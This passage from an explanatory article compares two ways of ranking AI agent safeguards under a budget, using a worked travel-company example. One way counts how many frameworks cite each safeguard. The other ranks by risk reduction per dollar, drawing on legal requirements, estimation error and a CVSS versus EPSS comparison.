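| Least privilege | $80,000 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls | $120,000 | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
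| Backups and undo | $40,000 | 2 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Because the safeguards overlap, the company multiplies the shares of each loss that they let through.

If it goes by coverage count, it buys the committee, documentation and monitoring, which use up the whole $260,000. The remaining expected losses are:

- hijackings: $600,000 × 0.95 × 0.80 = $456,000
- mistakes: $200,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = $162,450
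- misuse: $100,000 × 0.95 × 0.60 = $57,000

The total is $675,450. The company has spent $260,000 to prevent $224,550 of loss, so it would have been $35,450 better off buying nothing, unless the coverage also brings in customers or helps it avoid fines.

An organization that ranks safeguards by risk reduction per dollar has to recalculate the returns after each purchase. The table shows how much loss each safeguard would prevent per dollar at each stage.

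| Safeguard | Nothing bought yet | After least privilege | After backups as well | After separating untrusted text as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | $5.25 | bought | bought | bought |
| Backups and undo | $3.50 | $1.75 | bought | bought |
| Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls | $3.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | bought |
| Logging and monitoring | $1.80 | $1.02 | $0.95 | $0.59 |
| Governance committee | $0.45 | $0.24 | $0.21 | $0.12 |
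| System documentation | $0.17 | $0.08 | $0.03 | $0.03 |

The company buys least privilege, backups and the separation of untrusted text for $240,000. Its expected loss falls to $230,000: $120,000 from hijackings, $30,000 from mistakes and $80,000 from misuse. Each of the other safeguards would now cost more than the loss it would prevent, so the company should keep the remaining $20,000. None of the 36 combinations it could afford, including buying nothing, leaves a smaller loss.

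Least privilege accounts for most of the reduction in expected loss. It costs $80,000 and, by itself, leaves an expected loss of $480,000. The three most cited safeguards together cost $260,000 and leave a much higher expected loss.

The order matters less as the budget grows, because a company that can afford all six safeguards will buy them under either ranking. This table assumes the company keeps buying until it can't afford the next safeguard.

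| Budget | Loss left by coverage order | Loss left by risk reduction per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | $845,500 | $410,000 |
| $260,000 | $675,450 | $230,000 |
| $340,000 | $354,825 | $171,000 |
| $500,000 | $161,168 | $161,168 |

With a budget of $160,000, ranking by return per dollar narrowly misses the best plan. It selects least privilege and backups, but backups and the separation of untrusted text would use the whole budget and leave $400,000 of harm. The ranking achieves 98% of the greatest possible reduction. In simulations for *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) similarly found that ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100% of the best possible reduction at all but the smallest budgets, while simple formulas such as probability times impact sometimes achieved as little as 60%. Cox assumed that the measures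 did not affect one another, which is rarely true of agent safeguards.

### If the law requires the committee and the documents

Suppose the law requires the governance committee and the documentation. Together they cost $160,000, so the company has $100,000 left for other safeguards. Its best choice is least privilege, which brings its spending to $240,000 and leaves an expected loss of $451,250.

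The plan without the two required safeguards also costs $240,000 but leaves only $230,000. Obeying the law is therefore cheaper only if the expected yearly penalty for breaking it is more than about $221,000. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine is an expected penalty of only $100,000. If the law forbids the company to run the agent without the two safeguards, the company has to buy them or switch the agent off.

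The figure of $221,000 also assumes that the budget can't change. If the company could spend $400,000, it could buy the two required safeguards and the three it would have chosen itself, leaving $217,075 of annual loss. The extra $160,000 would prevent about $234,000 of loss. Obeying the law would then cost the company about $147,000 a year more than ignoring it, before any penalty.

The company should also look for a cheaper way to comply. Suppose the law would accept one named manager and a short technical file, at a total cost of $20,000. The company could then still afford all three safeguards it wanted, even if the manager and the file prevented no loss.

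### How wrong would the estimates have to be?

If the company's three choices (least privilege, backups and the separation of untrusted text) all work half as well as assumed, they leave $502,500 of harm. That is still much less than the $675,450 left by the three most cited safeguards when those work exactly as assumed. The two plans leave the same amount only if the company's choices work about 26% as well as assumed.

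With the halved effects, separating untrusted text would no longer be the right purchase. Least privilege, backups and monitoring would cost $220,000 together and leave $501,750 in losses, preventing slightly more loss for $20,000 less.

The estimate for the committee is the least certain, because nobody has tested such a committee. The best plan would include it only if it cut all three losses by more than 42.5%, rather than the estimated 5%. It might do that by stopping the company from running its most dangerous agents, but the company would then also have to count the profit lost from those agents.

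Misuse is the only loss that the coverage order reduces more than the company's own ranking does. The three most cited safeguards leave 57% of that loss, compared with 80% for the company's top three. But the coverage order would leave a smaller total loss only if misuse cost more than about $2 million a year, 20 times the assumed figure. The assumed figure could be that far off if the company counted only its own losses and the agent helped an employee find and hurt somebody. If the company included that harm, monitoring would rise from fourth place to second in its ranking by risk reduction per dollar, just behind least privilege.

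The comparison depends as much on the coverage counts as on the effects. Many security frameworks include least privilege, so suppose all five cite it and only three cite the committee. The company that follows the count would then buy least privilege, documentation and monitoring for $240,000. Its expected loss would be $373,500, and the gap between the two methods would shrink by more than two thirds.

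The company is most likely to make a mistake over its third purchase, where separating untrusted text returns $1.50 per dollar and monitoring returns $0.95. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, as in the earlier online shop example, the company would have about a 31% chance of ranking the two in the wrong order. Buying monitoring by mistake would leave $315,000 of harm, which is $85,000 more than under the best plan but less than half of what the coverage order leaves.

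A ranked list can also leave out a safeguard that another one depends on. Suppose the company can't apply least privilege to its agent until it has documented which data the agent uses. Documentation prevents very little loss by itself, so the company might leave it out and spend $260,000 on backups, the separation of untrusted text and monitoring, which would leave $306,000 in losses. Spending the same amount on documentation, least privilege and the separation of untrusted text would leave $295,000. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) describes a related problem, which is that buying from the top of a priority list may not give the best set of measures when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Comparing whole plans avoids both problems.

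### When the coverage count is the better guide

The invented counts in the example put the coverage order at a disadvantage. Across the six safeguards, the correlation between the count and the return on a first purchase is −0.71, so safeguards cited by more frameworks tend to have lower returns. If real counts had a strong positive correlation with returns, a company with poor estimates might do better to follow the count.

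Both the count and the estimate are noisy signals of a safeguard's true return. Plant breeders have the same problem when they choose which plants to breed from, and *Resource Allocation* states their standard formula, which also applies here:

average gain = i × r × σ

Here i depends on how selective the choice is, r is the correlation between the signal and the true value, and σ is the standard deviation of the true values.

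*Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* calls r "selection accuracy".

Suppose a company funds half of a long list of equally expensive safeguards, so that the selection intensity, i, is about 0.8, and the safeguards' true returns have a standard deviation of $2 per dollar. Compared with choosing at random, a signal with a correlation of 0.6 with true returns would raise the average return by about $0.96 per dollar, and one with a correlation of 0.4 would raise it by about $0.64. The signal with the higher correlation is the better guide, even if it comes from a simple count.

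If the errors in the estimates are independent of the true returns, and their standard deviation is e times as large as that of the true returns, the correlation is

r = 1 / √(1 + e²)

A count with a correlation of 0.4 would therefore beat the estimates only if e were more than about 2.3, which in this example means errors with a standard deviation of about $4.60 per dollar. A company that has never tested its agent and invents its percentages in a meeting might well make errors that large. Its estimates should improve once it attacks a copy of the agent with and without each safeguard.

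Lu and Smits (2026) prove more generally, in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, that if the share of candidates chosen stays the same, scaling down the errors never lowers the average true value of those chosen, whatever the distribution of values and errors. This doesn't always hold for a company that buys every safeguard with an estimated return above $1. Noisier estimates can make it miss safeguards that are only just worth buying, which raises the average return on its purchases even though the set of purchases is worse. The company therefore shouldn't judge its estimates by that average.

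The company can also combine the two signals. Let a and b be their correlations with the true return, and c their correlation with each other. The best weighted mix has a correlation with the true return of

√((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

The table uses 0.6 for the estimate and 0.4 for the count.

| Correlation between estimate and count | Correlation of the best mix with the true return |
|---|---|
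| 0.24 (independent errors) | 0.66 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 0.67 | 0.60 |

When the errors are independent, adding the count raises the average gain from $0.96 to about $1.05 per dollar, but in the last row it adds nothing. The count could add nothing if the person making the estimates read the frameworks first and assumed that widely cited safeguards work well, because the estimates would then repeat the frameworks' mistakes.

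*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes a similar result. When forecasts are unbiased, a mix with the best weights has no greater error variance than the best single forecast. But the company doesn't know the best weights, and if it gave a poor count half the weight, the mix could easily be worse than the estimate alone.

Even a good ranking tends to overstate the benefit of its top choices. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) explains that choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours candidates whose errors raised their scores. Before any purchase, the average estimated return of the six safeguards is $2.36, and that of least privilege is $5.25. If only half the variation in the estimates reflects real differences, a better prediction for least privilege is halfway between the two, or about $3.80. Applying the same correction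 to every safeguard leaves the order unchanged but lowers the expected savings, so the travel company should probably expect a remaining loss of more than $230,000.

Nobody seems to have measured these correlations for agent safeguards. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the risks that US federal documents address with experts' concern about those risks. The expert judgements come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, who were not asked which safeguards work or how hard each risk is to reduce. The comparison can therefore identify a serious risk that the documents neglect, but not the best safeguard against it.

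### A measured comparison from software security

The closest measured comparison is between two ways of ranking software flaws. Companies can't fix every published flaw at once, so they have to choose which to fix first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, from 0 to 10, based on features such as how easily an attacker can reach it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

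Security researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of exploited flaws that a method catches, not the number of frameworks that cite a safeguard. To avoid confusion, the figures below are labeled "share caught".

When EPSS's fourth version came out in March 2025, its developers compared it with the common rule of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more (Empirical Security, *Introducing EPSS v4*).

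| Method | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of fixes that address an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| EPSS, set to catch about as many | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

A company using EPSS would therefore have about an eighth as many flaws to fix for roughly the same protection. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released on 15 June 2026, scored 0.633 on a measure of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others. The fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data, and a random ranking would score about 0.025. Empirical Security sells support for EPSS, so independent tests are especially useful.

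In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ranked flaws by each method, using the scores available 30 days after a flaw's publication, and selected the top 5% of each list. They then counted how many of the selected flaws entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days. All the EPSS scores came from version 4.

| Flaws published | Flaws selected by each method | Later added to the catalogue | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
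|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS did much better on the 2025 flaws. The early 2026 results are too close to favour either method, especially with only 11 exploited flaws. Both methods missed more than half of the exploited flaws in each period.

Ties had a large effect on the CVSS results. In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list went to flaws chosen from a larger group that all scored 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by putting the earliest published flaws first, but under another rule the list could have included anywhere from three to nine exploited flaws. In early 2026, the range was one to five, so the choice of rule could change which method did better. Coverage counts are even more prone to ties, since a count out of five has only six possible values.

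In these results, combining two signals didn't always identify more exploited flaws than doubling the length of one list. In 2025, the two lists together contained 3,570 different flaws, including 19 of the 40 that were exploited. An EPSS list doubled to 3,837 flaws included 20. In early 2026, the two lists together included five of the 11 exploited flaws, while a doubled EPSS list still included three.

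Another combination, the government catalogue plus EPSS, did better. Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, examined 90 flaws that security companies had reported as exploited in 2022 and 2023. The catalogue contained 78 of them, and EPSS flagged 44. Together they caught 85, including seven that the catalogue had missed. This was an easier test than predicting future attacks, because the catalogue was from the end of the study period and already listed many of the exploited flaws.

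EPSS also has serious limits. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which only 19.9% of flaws that attackers later exploited had ever received an EPSS score above 0.5, and more than 22% had no score before the exploitation. The paper also notes that equipment in power substations gets very low scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it. A hostile government might attack it anyway, so a power company that relied on EPSS alone could neglect its most damaging flaws.

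The comparison only indirectly supports ranking safeguards by evidence of harm. A CVSS score measures severity, not citations, and EPSS estimates only the chance of an attack. To calculate risk reduction per dollar, a company would also need to know the damage from an attack and the cost of the fix. EPSS uses data on about 12,000 exploited flaws every month, whereas most companies have few or no agent incidents to learn from. Its success with good data therefore gives little reason to trust a travel company's guesses.

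### A procedure that uses both rankings

A company can use frameworks for what they do well without letting the count set its budget:

1. **Meet binding requirements.** List the laws and contracts that apply to the agent, and find the cheapest way to comply fully with each. Any safeguard that this pays for counts as already in place.
2. **Rank the rest by risk reduction per dollar.** Estimate each safeguard's effect as a range, recalculate after every purchase, and compare whole plans when the list is short. Stop when the next safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevents, even if there is money left.
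3. **Break near ties by coverage.** Suppose new tests show that separating untrusted text would cut the travel company's hijack losses by 40%, not 60%. As a third purchase, it would return $1.00 per dollar and monitoring would return $0.95. That difference is much smaller than the likely error, so the company can reasonably choose monitoring, which four frameworks cite.
4. **Use the frameworks to find omissions.** Look for safeguards that several frameworks cite but the company has not considered, and estimate their returns like any others.

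The last step could help the travel company straight away, because its list doesn't include human approval of risky actions. Suppose approval cost $20,000 a year and stopped a quarter of the remaining losses from hijackings and mistakes. Under the original estimates, the company could pay for approval with its leftover $20,000, and its expected loss would fall from $230,000 to $192,500.
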